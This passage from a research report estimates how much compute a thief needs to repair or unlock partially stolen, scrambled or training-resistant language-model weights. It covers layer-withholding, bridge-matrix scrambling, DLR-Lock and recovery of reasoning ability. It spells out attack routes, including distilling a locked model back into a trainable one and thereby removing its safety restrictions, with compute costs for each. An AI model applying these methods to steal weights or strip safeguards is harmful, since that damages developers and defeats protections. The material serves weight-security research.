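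SOLID's method for choosing how many layers to hide also assumes a short attack. It gives the hidden layers random weights and measures the model's loss before any retraining. It then hides the smallest number of initial layers for which this loss is within 5% of the loss with every layer randomised. The reasoning is that fine-tuning barely changes the weights of a large network, so the starting loss should predict how much of the model an attacker recovers. For the four models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, a higher starting loss was strongly associated with less recovery (correlations between −0.92 and −0.98), but for OPT-350M the correlation was only −0.33. An attacker who trains for billions of tokens will change the weights much more, and the starting loss may then predict recovery much less well.

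Pruned models give some reason to expect that longer training would work. Xu and colleagues restored a model missing half its layers to useful performance with 50 billion tokens, about 40 times the largest budget here, although their pruning method chose which layers to remove. Testing the first layer of Llama 2 7B at 20 tokens per missing parameter would take 4 billion tokens and about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, one chip would need about five days. The run would show whether the protection comes from the layer's position or mostly from how little training the attacks used.

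### Weight release schemes

A developer can publish weights in a changed form that still runs, instead of hiding layers. TaylorMLP does this by replacing the weight matrices of the feed-forward blocks with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function. Adding up the terms to get each block's output can make the model up to eight times slower. The slowdown is meant to discourage large-scale use while still letting people try the model.

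The feed-forward weights count as withheld here, because the user never receives them in their original form. They could make up as much as two thirds of the weights in the layers. But in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) extracted the original weights from the published version. If an attacker can calculate the missing weights, estimates based on retraining no longer apply, and withholding a large fraction of the weights gives no protection.

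Yang and colleagues argue that such schemes need security definitions like those in cryptography, and propose three. The first requires that no efficient attacker can get within a set distance of the original weights, except with negligible probability. The second requires that nobody can reproduce the released model's outputs with less compute than it takes to run that model. The third requires that an attacker who sees two sets of weights trained on the same data cannot tell which set a release came from. They prove that, under some assumptions about the attacker's compute, any scheme meeting the second or third definition also meets the first.

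The first definition is too weak for missing layers, because it does not count an attack as successful if the attacker trains a replacement that works equally well but has different weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that practical attacks may not need the exact weights. Unlike MC-hardness, none of the three definitions compares the attacker's compute with the compute needed to train the model. A developer who hides a few layers would need that comparison to know how much protection this gives.

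### Partial merging and public starting weights

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one model into a single model that can do all of their tasks. In partial merging, each participant shares the first layers of their copy and keeps the later ones private. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* (Wu, Hao and Lim, ICML 2026) tested whether one participant could clone another's complete model.

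By default the participants shared 75% of the layers, so the attacker lacked the last quarter. The attacker froze the layers they had and trained a replacement for the private part on the victim's answers, usually with only about 100 queries. The main experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The victim's task was recognising either textures or types of land in satellite photographs. For the smallest model, the clone's accuracy depended strongly on what the attacker knew:

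| What the attacker knew | Textures | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the shared layers nor the private part's structure | 2% | 16% |
| The shared layers only | 37% | 54% |
| The shared layers and the private part's structure | 85% | 98% |
| For comparison: the partially merged model | 53% | 68% |

The attacker in these three cases had none of the victim's data. The large gain from knowing the structure is probably due largely to the starting weights. All participants began with the same public model, so an attacker who knew the structure could fill the private layers with that model's weights and lack only the changes made by fine-tuning. An attacker who didn't know the structure had to build a substitute of a different shape.

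Wu and colleagues also varied how many layers the participants shared, from 1 to 11. Clones generally became more accurate as more layers were shared. On textures they overtook the merged model at seven shared layers, and on satellite photographs they beat it at nearly every split except the one with a single shared layer. The private layers were always the last ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their position. The results were also erratic. With the largest model, an attacker who knew only the structure reached 94% on satellite photographs, while one who also had the shared layers and some of the victim's data reached only 63%.

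Restoring these image models took far fewer examples than restoring the language models that Huang and colleagues attacked, even though the share of layers missing was ten times as large. The image models' tasks were much narrower, but the public starting weights probably helped too. Someone who stole part of a company's fine-tuned version of an open language model would have the same advantage, since they could download the original and train from there. They would not have it if the developer had pretrained the model privately.

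## Complete weights in an unusable form

The attackers described so far lacked some of the model's weights. An attacker can also hold every weight and still not have what they want, either because the pieces are incompatible or because the model runs but is very hard to train further. Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research defend a shared model by repeatedly altering its weights so that pieces copied at different times do not work together. Apple's DLR-Lock changes the structure of a published model so that fine-tuning takes much more compute. Both groups measured how much training an attacker would need to get around their defence.

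### Collecting the stages of a shared model

In the networks that Long and colleagues describe, several participants hold copies of each pipeline stage, so that the model survives when one of them leaves. Let R be the number of copies and p the share of the network's computers that the attacker controls. The network assigns computers at random, so the attacker's chance of getting any particular copy is about p. By leaving and rejoining under new names, the attacker can keep drawing new stages while holding on to the old ones. After T time steps they have had RT chances to get a given stage, and the expected share of stages still missing is

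(1 − p)^(RT)

If the stages are equal in size, this is also the expected withheld fraction. For an attacker with 0.1% of the computers, in a network with 50 stages and 10 copies of each, it gives:

| Time steps | Stages still missing | Chance of holding all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | practically zero |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 9 billion |
| 300 | 5% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.8% |

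Without further protection, the withheld fraction shrinks exponentially. An attacker who stops after 300 steps lacks two or three stages and could try to retrain them.

The formula assumes that computers are randomly reassigned to stages at every step. A network could slow attackers down, but not stop them, by leaving computers at the stage they already hold, because training and serving a model can take millions of steps. Pieces collected early in training also go out of date as the weights change, but pieces of a finished model stay valid.

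### Transforms that cancel only at the same moment

To stop this, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, suppose stage 1 starts multiplying its output by 2 and stage 2 starts dividing its input by 2. The model works as before. Later they repeat this with a factor of 3, so stage 1 now multiplies by 6 and stage 2 divides by 6. A thief who copied stage 1 before the second change and stage 2 after it gets vectors a third of the right size.

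The real scheme uses a random invertible matrix T instead of a number. One stage multiplies its last weight matrix V by T, and the next stage multiplies its first matrix U by the inverse:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U, so that VT × T⁻¹U = VU

Both stages then delete T. An attacker who wants to join pieces from different times needs the product of all the transforms in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose vectors have 2,048 entries, the matrix contains about 4.2 million numbers. Participants see the latest transform at their own boundaries, which would let them join pieces one step apart, so the network makes newcomers wait two steps.

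In a transformer, the attacker also cannot collect the stages a pair at a time. The residual connection normally carries a vector past a layer unchanged. Here the vectors entering and leaving a stage have different transforms, so the connection needs a bridge matrix to convert one form into the other, and that matrix depends on both boundaries. Without the bridge matrices, the attacker has to collect every stage within three consecutive transform steps. For the attacker in the table, the chance of doing so in any given three steps is about 10⁻⁷⁶.

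This chance rises steeply with the attacker's share of the network. Long and colleagues give values of up to 1% for p and up to about 100 for R. With 50 stages and both values at their maximum, their formula gives an 8% chance in every three steps. They recommend keeping 3pR below about 0.2, but it is 3 in this example. Rules that stop computers from changing stages quickly would make the attack much harder than the formula implies.

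The scrambling has little effect on honest participants. In tests on two small models, 10,000 transforms changed perplexity by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a new transform every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3%. These figures are for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Matrices that also stretch vectors make retraining somewhat harder for an attacker, but too much stretching ruins the network's own training. Stretching of up to about 10% raised the final loss of the largest GPT-2 model from 3.16 to 4.48.

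The one known way to recover the bridge matrix without retraining requires the same vectors to pass through a boundary at both times. The attacker can then calculate the matrix directly, with almost no compute. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because inputs keep changing and the network can check for participants who send false vectors. They ran all their experiments on single machines, so neither the attack nor the checks have been tested with real participants.

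### Retraining a scrambled Llama model

Long and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can undo the scrambling. They treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and made every layer incompatible with the next. They did this with Meta's published weights and with weights they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The resulting models had perplexities above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. The researchers then trained all the weights of these models on FineWeb.

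In this test, the scrambled models needed at least 60% of the compute used to train a model from scratch to reach a perplexity of 20, and about 80% to reach 17. The model trained from scratch reached 17 after 20 billion tokens, the compute-optimal number for its size, so the scrambled models needed about 16 billion. With stretching transforms, reaching 17 took about as much compute as training from scratch.

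A fixed saving in tokens would explain the rise from 60% to 80%. If reaching 20 from scratch takes 10 billion tokens, for example, the scrambled weights save 4 billion tokens at either target. If the saving is fixed, the ratio would keep rising for stricter targets, as it did for heavily pruned models.

Long and colleagues express their result as an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = C(M′) / C(M)

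C(M) is the compute the network uses to train the model, and C(M′) is the compute an attacker uses to get an equally good one, including the compute for taking part. The term "excludable" comes from economics, where it describes a good whose owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. If the ratio of C(M′) to C(M) is too low, attackers can offer the model outside the network, and participants may never earn back what they spent on training.

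The retraining test gives a ratio of at least 0.6, far above the 0.1 that Long and colleagues consider high enough to stop individuals and small coalitions. They cite training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars, so a ratio of 0.1 would mean tens of millions, which a mid-sized technology company could pay.

Whether an attacker gains much by stealing the weights depends on how good a new model they could train with the compute needed to restore the stolen one. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so a new model trained with a tenth of the original compute has a loss about 12% higher, which an attacker avoids by stealing if the ratio is 0.1. At 0.6 the difference is only 2.6%, and most attackers would do nearly as well to train their own model. A threshold of 0.1 therefore still leaves a well-funded attacker with a good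 reason to steal, while the measured ratio of 0.6 leaves very little.

### Limits of the retraining test

The 0.6 figure's main weakness is that it comes from one experiment on a single model size and may not apply more widely. Almost anyone could carry out the attack at that size, because training 1 billion parameters on 16 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations, or three days on one chip at the speed assumed earlier. The protection matters only for much larger models, and there are no measurements for those.

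The compute-optimal baseline also makes the defence look stronger than a typical training run would. The median for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters is 1,040 training tokens per parameter, or about 1 trillion tokens for a model of this size. The 16 billion tokens of retraining are 1.5% of that.

But this does not mean that 1.5% would restore an overtrained model. Meta's original has a perplexity of about 19 on FineWeb, so a scrambled copy retrained to 17 predicts this text better than the original. Meta trained the original on a much wider range of data, and the test doesn't show whether the retrained copy recovered what the original learned from that data. The weights trained only on FineWeb give a cleaner comparison, and for those, 60% to 80% is a fair estimate of the recovery ratio of a compute-optimal model, at least with this way of retraining.

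Real attackers may also face less damage than the test assumes. A stage in a large model would usually contain several layers, all copied at the same moment and still compatible with each other. Long and colleagues report in their appendix a search over learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ (typical for fine-tuning a working model) to 3 × 10⁻⁴ (typical for training from scratch). The best rate was near the top of this range when many boundaries were incompatible, and closer to the fine-tuning rate when only a few were. This suggests that a few incompatible boundaries leave most of the model intact and might take much less training to repair. They published compute figures only for the case with many, so repeating the test with one, two, four and eight scrambled boundaries would help test this.

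The amount of missing information also suggests that retraining could be more efficient. The attacker lacks only one bridge matrix per boundary, although the withheld fraction is formally 100% because none of the pieces fit together. A bridge matrix has d² entries, of which about d²/2 are independent if the matrix is orthogonal, while a standard layer has 12d² parameters. The unknown numbers are therefore about 4% to 8% of the model with one layer per stage, and less than 1% with ten.

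At 20 tokens per unknown number, the repair would take 0.8 to 1.7 billion tokens, but the measured figure was 16 billion, 10 to 20 times as many. One explanation is that the simple token rule fails badly when the damage affects every layer. Another is that training all the weights at once is a poor way to find the bridge matrices, because it also changes weights that were already good. Long and colleagues varied the learning rate but otherwise used a training library's default settings, so their search was too narrow to distinguish between these explanations.

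Research on model merging makes the second explanation more plausible. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses learned transforms to align the internal vectors of separately trained models. Averaging the aligned weights of two language models with 160 million parameters caused almost no loss, and doing the same for models with billions of parameters caused only a small loss. The method may not work for an attacker with scrambled pieces, because it starts from complete, working models. But it shows that training can find large transforms of this kind when it is designed specifically to find them.

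Attackers can also undo some disguises by calculation, as Yang and colleagues did with TaylorMLP. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a similar reconstruction for models fine-tuned from public ones. Neither attack applies directly to a shared model trained from scratch. The work of Long and colleagues seems to have no published reply or independent replication, so the 0.6 comes from one group's attempt to break its own defence.

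### A working model that resists training

Invertible transforms can't protect a model whose developer publishes all the weights at once. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, point out that an attacker can cancel the transform by multiplying the neighbouring matrices together. Long and colleagues avoid this problem only because their attacker's pieces come from different times.

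DLR-Lock, the method of Sakamoto and colleagues, is for developers who want people to run a model but not to adapt it, for example to remove its safety restrictions. It replaces each feed-forward block, also called an MLP, with a long chain of very thin layers. Each thin layer computes

h(i+1) = h(i) + a(i) × U(i) σ(V(i) norm(h(i)))

A thin layer first normalises the vector h, and V then compresses it to a few numbers. The simple function σ acts on each of these, U expands the result to full size, and a is a learned scaling factor. In Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 596 million parameters, the vectors have 1,024 entries and V compresses them to 32. Each thin layer has about 66,000 parameters, so a chain of 141 has as many as the original block.

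Running the model requires keeping only the current vector in memory, but training it also requires the vectors from every thin layer for the backward pass, so memory use grows with the length of the chain. Freezing the chains does not remove this requirement, because gradients still have to pass through them. An attacker can recompute the vectors instead of storing them, but this raises the compute from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token.

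Sakamoto and colleagues made the locked model by distillation. They first trained each chain separately to copy its block, then trained all the chains together to match the original model's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely next tokens. The locked model was as good as the original on web text, with a perplexity of 14.9, but it lost some knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter model locked the same way fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute these drops partly to using different text from the original developer's and partly to a distillation budget that was small for the larger model.

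Fine-tuning the locked Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text took at least 6.4 times as much compute as fine-tuning the original to the same loss, and the locked model never reached the original's best loss. The extra training needed depended on the task. On source code, other locked models needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as their unlocked versions, and they learned to classify the sentiment of sentences in about the same number of steps. All the training runs with locked models were slower in practice, because long chains of small operations use graphics processors inefficiently.

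### Distilling the blocks back

An attacker who wants to adapt the model many times, or to share an unlocked copy, could reverse the process once. Sakamoto and colleagues tested this by keeping the attention and embedding weights, replacing each chain with an ordinary feed-forward block with random weights, and distilling from the locked model. The replaced blocks hold about 263 million parameters, so the attacker lacks 44% of the model in usable form but can use the complete locked model as the teacher.

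The attack used the same two phases as the locking, with up to 500,000 steps of training the blocks separately and up to 300,000 steps of training them together. Among the combinations with the best perplexities, the one that needed the least compute used 50,000 separate and 300,000 joint steps, or about 2.7 billion tokens and 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is slightly more compute than the locking took, about 50 times as much as a single fine-tuning run, and about a fifth of the compute for a compute-optimal model of the same size. These figures leave out the compute for running the teacher, which adds roughly 40% and raises the fifth to about a quarter.

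Sakamoto and colleagues call the one-fifth figure a lower bound because perplexity was still falling when the training stopped. It is a lower bound only for full recovery with the combinations they tried. Like other measured recovery requirements, it is an upper bound for the perplexity the attack reached. The figure also depends on where they chose to stop, since the best results came from the longest joint training they tested in this comparison. A limit of 100,000 or 1 million steps would have given a different fraction.

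A developer who overtrained a model of this size on 6,800 tokens per parameter, the median for models with under 1 billion parameters, would use about 1.4 × 10²² operations. The attack takes 0.05% of that, or about five hours on one chip at the assumed speed. An attacker also can't use the locked model to recover the performance it lost when it was locked. For the 8-billion-parameter version, regaining the missing 15 points on MMLU would require other data or another teacher.

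The main experiment gave the attacker the same text collection, Nemotron-CC, that the researchers had used for the locking. In a second experiment, they compared it with C4, an older public collection of web text. This time they skipped the separate training of each block and distilled for 10 billion tokens, using 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about two thirds of a compute-optimal budget:

| Text used for distillation | Final perplexity |
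|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, as used for the locking | 15.20 |
| C4, cleaned | 15.70 |
| C4, raw | 16.05 |

Training on the wrong text gave the attacker a perplexity 3% to 6% higher for the same compute. Sakamoto and colleagues report this gap at every budget, so reaching a given perplexity takes more compute without the right data, but they do not say how much more. The test text also appears to come from Nemotron-CC, so some of the gap may arise because the model trained on that collection had seen similar text, rather than because it recovered better. Measuring benchmark scores for the three models would separate the two effects.

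Attackers could also convert only some of the blocks back and leave the rest locked. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test this, although it would have shown how the required compute changes with the number of blocks to replace.

### The value of a working teacher

The two attacks differ by a factor of about four in their share of a compute-optimal budget:

| | Scrambled Llama 3.2 1B | Locked Qwen3-0.6B |
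|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | All weights, but no two layers fit together | A complete model that works |
| Weights that start from random values | None | All feed-forward blocks, 44% of the model |
| Source of training signal | Ordinary text | The locked model's probabilities for 1,000 tokens |
| Training tokens | About 16 billion | About 2.7 billion |
| Share of compute-optimal budget | About 80% | About 18%, or 24% with the teacher's compute |
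| Level reached | Same perplexity as a compute-optimal model | Lowest perplexity tested, still falling |

The attacker on the locked model needed less training even though 44% of the weights started from random values. The teacher is probably a large part of the reason, since it provides far more information per token than text does and lets the attacker train each block separately. The intact weights also helped, because attention layers and embeddings that already fit together give each new block usable inputs from the start, whereas every layer of the scrambled model receives vectors it can't use.

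The targets also differ, so the factor of four does not measure how much a teacher helps. Measuring that would require retraining the scrambled Llama twice, once on ordinary text and once with a working copy as teacher.

That experiment would also be closer to the threat a shared network faces. The business model Long and colleagues describe depends on selling access to the finished model, so an attacker who has collected incompatible pieces can also buy its answers. Those answers would contain less information than the 1,000 probabilities per token in the Apple test, and the network could limit how many one customer buys. Even so, an attacker with scrambled weights and a teacher might get well below 0.6, and the published test does not cover that case.

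## Data for reasoning and other post-trained abilities

Most of the recovery experiments so far measured perplexity on web text or scores on short tests, but much of a current model's value comes from post-training, which follows pretraining on large amounts of text. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt (for example by running the model's code against tests), and training makes successful attempts more likely. Anyone can collect web text, but developers usually keep their example answers, graders and practice environments private, so a thief who copied only the weights would not have them.

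Perplexity can also hide damage because it averages over all tokens. Suppose a repaired model makes one extra fatal mistake per 10,000 tokens, which would hardly change its perplexity. It would finish a 200-token answer without such a mistake 98% of the time, but would finish 10,000 tokens of reasoning without one only 37% of the time. Real models correct some of their errors, so this arithmetic exaggerates the effect.

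### How far reasoning falls

In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B, an open model that can write out long reasoning before it answers. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve, was near zero once 10% of the layers were removed. With two or three of the 36 layers missing, giving the model more tokens to reason with no longer helped much. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) had already reported that GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were missing, while MMLU scores held up better even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. The kind of task therefore seems to matter as well as the length of the answer.

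Those tests had no replacement layers. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for methods that replace several consecutive layers with one new layer and freeze the other weights. With a linear layer as the replacement, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 63% on GSM8K when its depth was cut by 12.5%, 49% when it was cut by 19% and 14% when it was cut by 25%. The intact model scored 79% in tests by Shrestha and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell faster, from 59% after a 7% cut to 4% after a 21% cut. A full transformer layer may be a better replacement, since with one the base version of Llama 3.1 8B still scored 24% after a 37.5% cut.

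Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, followed several abilities through a longer repair. They removed about 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by narrowing its feed-forward blocks. They then trained it on answers written by the original model, and finally on its own answers with the original as teacher. These are the scores when they chose the weights to remove with Wanda, the method that Xu and colleagues also used:

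| Test | Original | After removal | After training on the original's answers | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, average of 2024 to 2026 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 46.4 | 4.2 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54.5 | 26.8 | 45.5 | 42.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 23.0 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 19.5 |

The model regained about two thirds of its original score in mathematics and a little over half in programming. Instruction following hardly changed, though the original did poorly on that test too. The last stage used at most about 1 billion tokens. The law that Chen and colleagues fitted predicts that a Llama model of the same size, after similar damage and repair, would have a perplexity only about 25% above the original's. The two results come from different models and pruning methods, but they show how a moderate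 rise in perplexity could accompany a large loss in reasoning.

After training on the original model's answers, the AIME score was 36.8 with 25% of the weights removed, but only 12.5 with 35% removed. Which weights were removed mattered about as much as how many. With 25% removed, four existing methods of choosing the weights led to final AIME scores between 12 and 42, and the method that Jiang and colleagues propose led to 48.5. A thief can't choose which weights are missing, so they could end up anywhere in this range or below it.

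The damage also varies between models. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set 30% of the weights to zero in twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and measured the change in loss on mathematics, programming and question-answering texts. The changes differed by a factor of about 100 across the models, and the ability that suffered most depended on the model family.

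### Which data restores it

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, compared several kinds of repair data directly. They removed 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and repaired it in four ways, with the same prompts and the same number of training steps:

| Repair | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Published answers | 25.9 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
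| Answers written by the original model | 32.8 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| Published answers, with the original's probabilities for each token | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| The damaged model's own answers, with the original's probabilities | 62.7 | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Original model, for comparison | 88.1 | 75.0 | 75.2 |

The method in the second-to-last row is on-policy distillation. The damaged model writes an answer, and the original model provides its next-token probabilities at every position. This corrects the damaged model's own mistakes, mostly repeating itself until it reaches the length limit.

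The repair used 250 million tokens of the model's own text and took 8.5 hours on eight graphics processors. About 1 billion parameters were missing, so the repair used a quarter of a token per missing parameter, compared with 20 in the simplest rule. Two more passes through the prompts raised the average to 55.4, or 74% of the original model's average.

On-policy distillation requires the original model's probabilities for text that the thief supplies, which paid interfaces would not normally provide. A thief would usually have to train instead on published answers, which are free, or on answers bought from the original model, if its developer sells access. At the same number of steps, the thief would recover 28% of the original's average score with published answers or 38% with bought ones, compared with 64% with on-policy distillation.

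Shrestha and colleagues also found that training a pruned model on the original model's own answers worked better than training it on published ones. After training on about 90,000 published answers, their pruned Llama model retained on average 32% of the original's scores in mathematics, programming and summarising. After training on the original's answers to the same prompts, it retained 63%. This second version kept 98% of the original's MMLU score but only 39% of its score on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks.

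These experiments compare two kinds of answers to prompts, so they do not show how either would compare with plain web text. In the closest test, NVIDIA pruned a reasoning model and tried several mixtures of repair data in runs of about 6 billion tokens. A mixture of 70% post-training data and 30% pretraining data gave the best mathematics scores (*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, 2025). *Think Before You Prune* (2025) finds a similar advantage for a reasoning model's own text over pretraining text, but for choosing which weights to remove, not for repairing the model. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes training on long texts as critical for preserving reasoning in smaller versions of a model.

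The repair data also has to cover each ability separately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the programming prompts in the on-policy repair with more of the other prompts, the HumanEval score was 0.6 rather than 43.9. Without mathematics prompts, the GSM8K score was 8.0 rather than 62.7. The choice of web text had a far smaller effect in the DLR-Lock attack. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found the same problem in pruned models that other researchers had repaired mostly with GSM8K data. These models did reasonably well on GSM8K but often wrote nonsense on other tests. A thief who doesn't know about a specialised skill of the original model would probably not recover it.

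Repeating a small set of examples is a poor substitute for training on more varied ones. In distillation experiments on three small models, Cheng and colleagues kept the training budget at about 200,000 tokens and changed only how much of the text was distinct. When each example appeared about twelve times, the loss on question answering rose by 0.29 in the smallest model and 4.85 in the largest. With nine times as much distinct data, the loss fell by nearly 1 in all three. None of these models had missing weights, but a thief with only a few hundred good examples could face the same problem.

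### What the remaining layers keep

Some of these repairs used little data, which suggests that much of what post-training taught the model is still in the remaining layers. Zhang and colleagues removed 4 of a model's 36 layers and, before any repair, let it try each problem many times. On GSM8K it solved 49% of the problems with one attempt, and 91% when any of 64 attempts could count. The intact model solved 88% with one attempt. The comparison favors the damaged model, because the intact one would also do better with 64 attempts, but it shows that the damaged model could still find most of the solutions. The result was much weaker on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where the score rose from 3% to only 20%, against 75% for the intact model.

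Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found that reasoning models with missing weights can still solve a problem but fail to finish their response. They set 60% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and gave it mathematics problems that the intact model had solved. It solved 78% of them, gave a wrong answer to 5% and failed to finish the other 17%. Of all its unfinished attempts on this test, 41% already contained the right answer. Allowing four times as many tokens barely helped, because the model was repeating itself. Adding a fixed vector to its activations made it finish more often and raised its accuracy, without any training. With 70% of the weights set to zero, the model mostly no longer recognised where to stop. Their method removes weights throughout the model and adjusts the rest to compensate, so it probably does less harm than losing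 the same share in whole layers.

In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026) made the most successful repair of a large model. They cut NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super by 38%, from 120 to 74 billion parameters, and trained the smaller model on 116 billion tokens with the original as teacher. The smaller model kept 95% of the original's average score on nine benchmarks. The training took about 2.5 tokens per missing parameter, and the whole project took 64 hours on 128 graphics processors. However, they kept all the main layers and removed the parameters from the model's experts, after searching for the cuts that would do the least harm.

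Other experiments suggest that some of the ability is actually lost. Shrestha and colleagues tested models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single token, so the model cannot get stuck in a loop. Accuracy across three models with a quarter of their layers removed fell to 29% on average, and training on the original models' answers recovered only part of the loss. Even after they trained all the weights on about 54,000 of the original model's solutions to GSM8K practice problems, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen reached 65.2% against 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3% against 46.1%.

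More training does not necessarily close this gap. A public NVIDIA model made from half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B was repaired by training on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as teacher. After further training on the original's answers, it still scored only 24% on GSM8K. According to Shrestha and colleagues, its developers reported better results only after adding stages of fine-tuning on mathematics, code and instructions. Some of the gap may also come from the pruned models having fewer layers, whereas a thief would restore the missing ones.

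An intact model can be taught to reason with little data, which helps to reconcile these results. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) reports that training on 1,000 solutions written by a stronger model raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 66% to 80%. Even if each solution had 20,000 tokens and training went through them ten times, this would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly a day on one chip at the speed assumed earlier. That model could already reason well before this training. The model s1.1-7B started closer to scratch, as an ordinary instruction-tuned model that learned to reason at length from about 1,000 examples.

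Wang and colleagues then removed layers from s1.1-7B and trained it on the same 1,000 examples, but this did not restore its long reasoning. For Qwen3-8B they also tried 10,000 examples, which helped more, but the model still performed far worse than the intact one when two or three layers were missing. The likely reason is that a few examples can teach a model to use skills it acquired in pretraining, such as arithmetic, but cannot replace those skills when the layers that held them are missing. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) supports this. It finds that mathematics depends on a few specific layers, which are the same before and after post-training. A thief who lacks those layers would have to rebuild the underlying skills before a small set of reasoning examples could work.

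Reinforcement learning also works badly on a model that is still damaged. Zhang and colleagues used two standard algorithms to reward their pruned 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The model never scored above 1% on any of the four tests, because it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. The Atari agents that lost their saved games had a similar problem. Shrestha and colleagues had more success starting from models already repaired with the original's answers. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model from 33% to 42% of its original GSM8K score, and a Mistral model from 40% to 61%.

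### Post-training's share of the original cost

Let P be the compute for pretraining, S the compute for post-training, and R the compute for repairing the pretrained abilities. If the thief has to repeat a fraction k of the post-training, the recovery ratio is

r = (R + kS) / (P + S)

Take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and a tenth of its weights missing. P is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 20-token rule gives R = 5.9 × 10²². The table assumes that post-training made up either 10% or 50% of the developer's total compute:

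| Post-training the thief has to repeat | r if post-training was 10% of the total | r if post-training was 50% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| All of it | 11% | 50% |

A large post-training budget makes theft more attractive if the remaining layers keep the post-trained behaviour, because the thief gets the benefit of that compute without having to spend it. If the thief has to repeat all of the post-training, the budget instead protects the model, and the number of missing weights hardly affects the ratio. Doubling R in the bottom right cell raises r only from 50.5% to 50.9%.

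A thief with suitable prompts and the original model as a teacher could come close to the top row when the damage is light, as the Nemotron repair suggests. Someone with only public data would more likely fall in the middle, since many examples are published for common skills such as school mathematics. The bottom row is most plausible for skills the developer taught with private tasks and graders. Even there, r understates the difficulty, because it includes only compute and not the work of writing new tasks and graders.

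## Recovery compared with pretraining from scratch and distillation through an API

An attacker with part of a model has a reason to repair it only if the alternatives take more compute or money. The attacker could instead train a similar model from scratch, train one on answers bought through the original's API, or try to steal the whole model in compressed form. Training a similar model from scratch takes less compute every year, which limits how long partial weights stay valuable.

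### The falling cost of training from scratch

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, adds that this figure includes post-training. A reply in the thread points out that the largest models may have used more.

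At the speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At an assumed round rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The run would cost about 1.4% of that.

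Much of the rest presumably pays for serving customers and for research. A thief gets the results of that research along with the weights, while someone who trains from scratch has to know how to train well. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. A competitor that needs three times the compute for the same result would pay $420 million for a new model, so it would save more by stealing one.

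The compute needed for a given level of ability falls quickly as training methods improve. To measure how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

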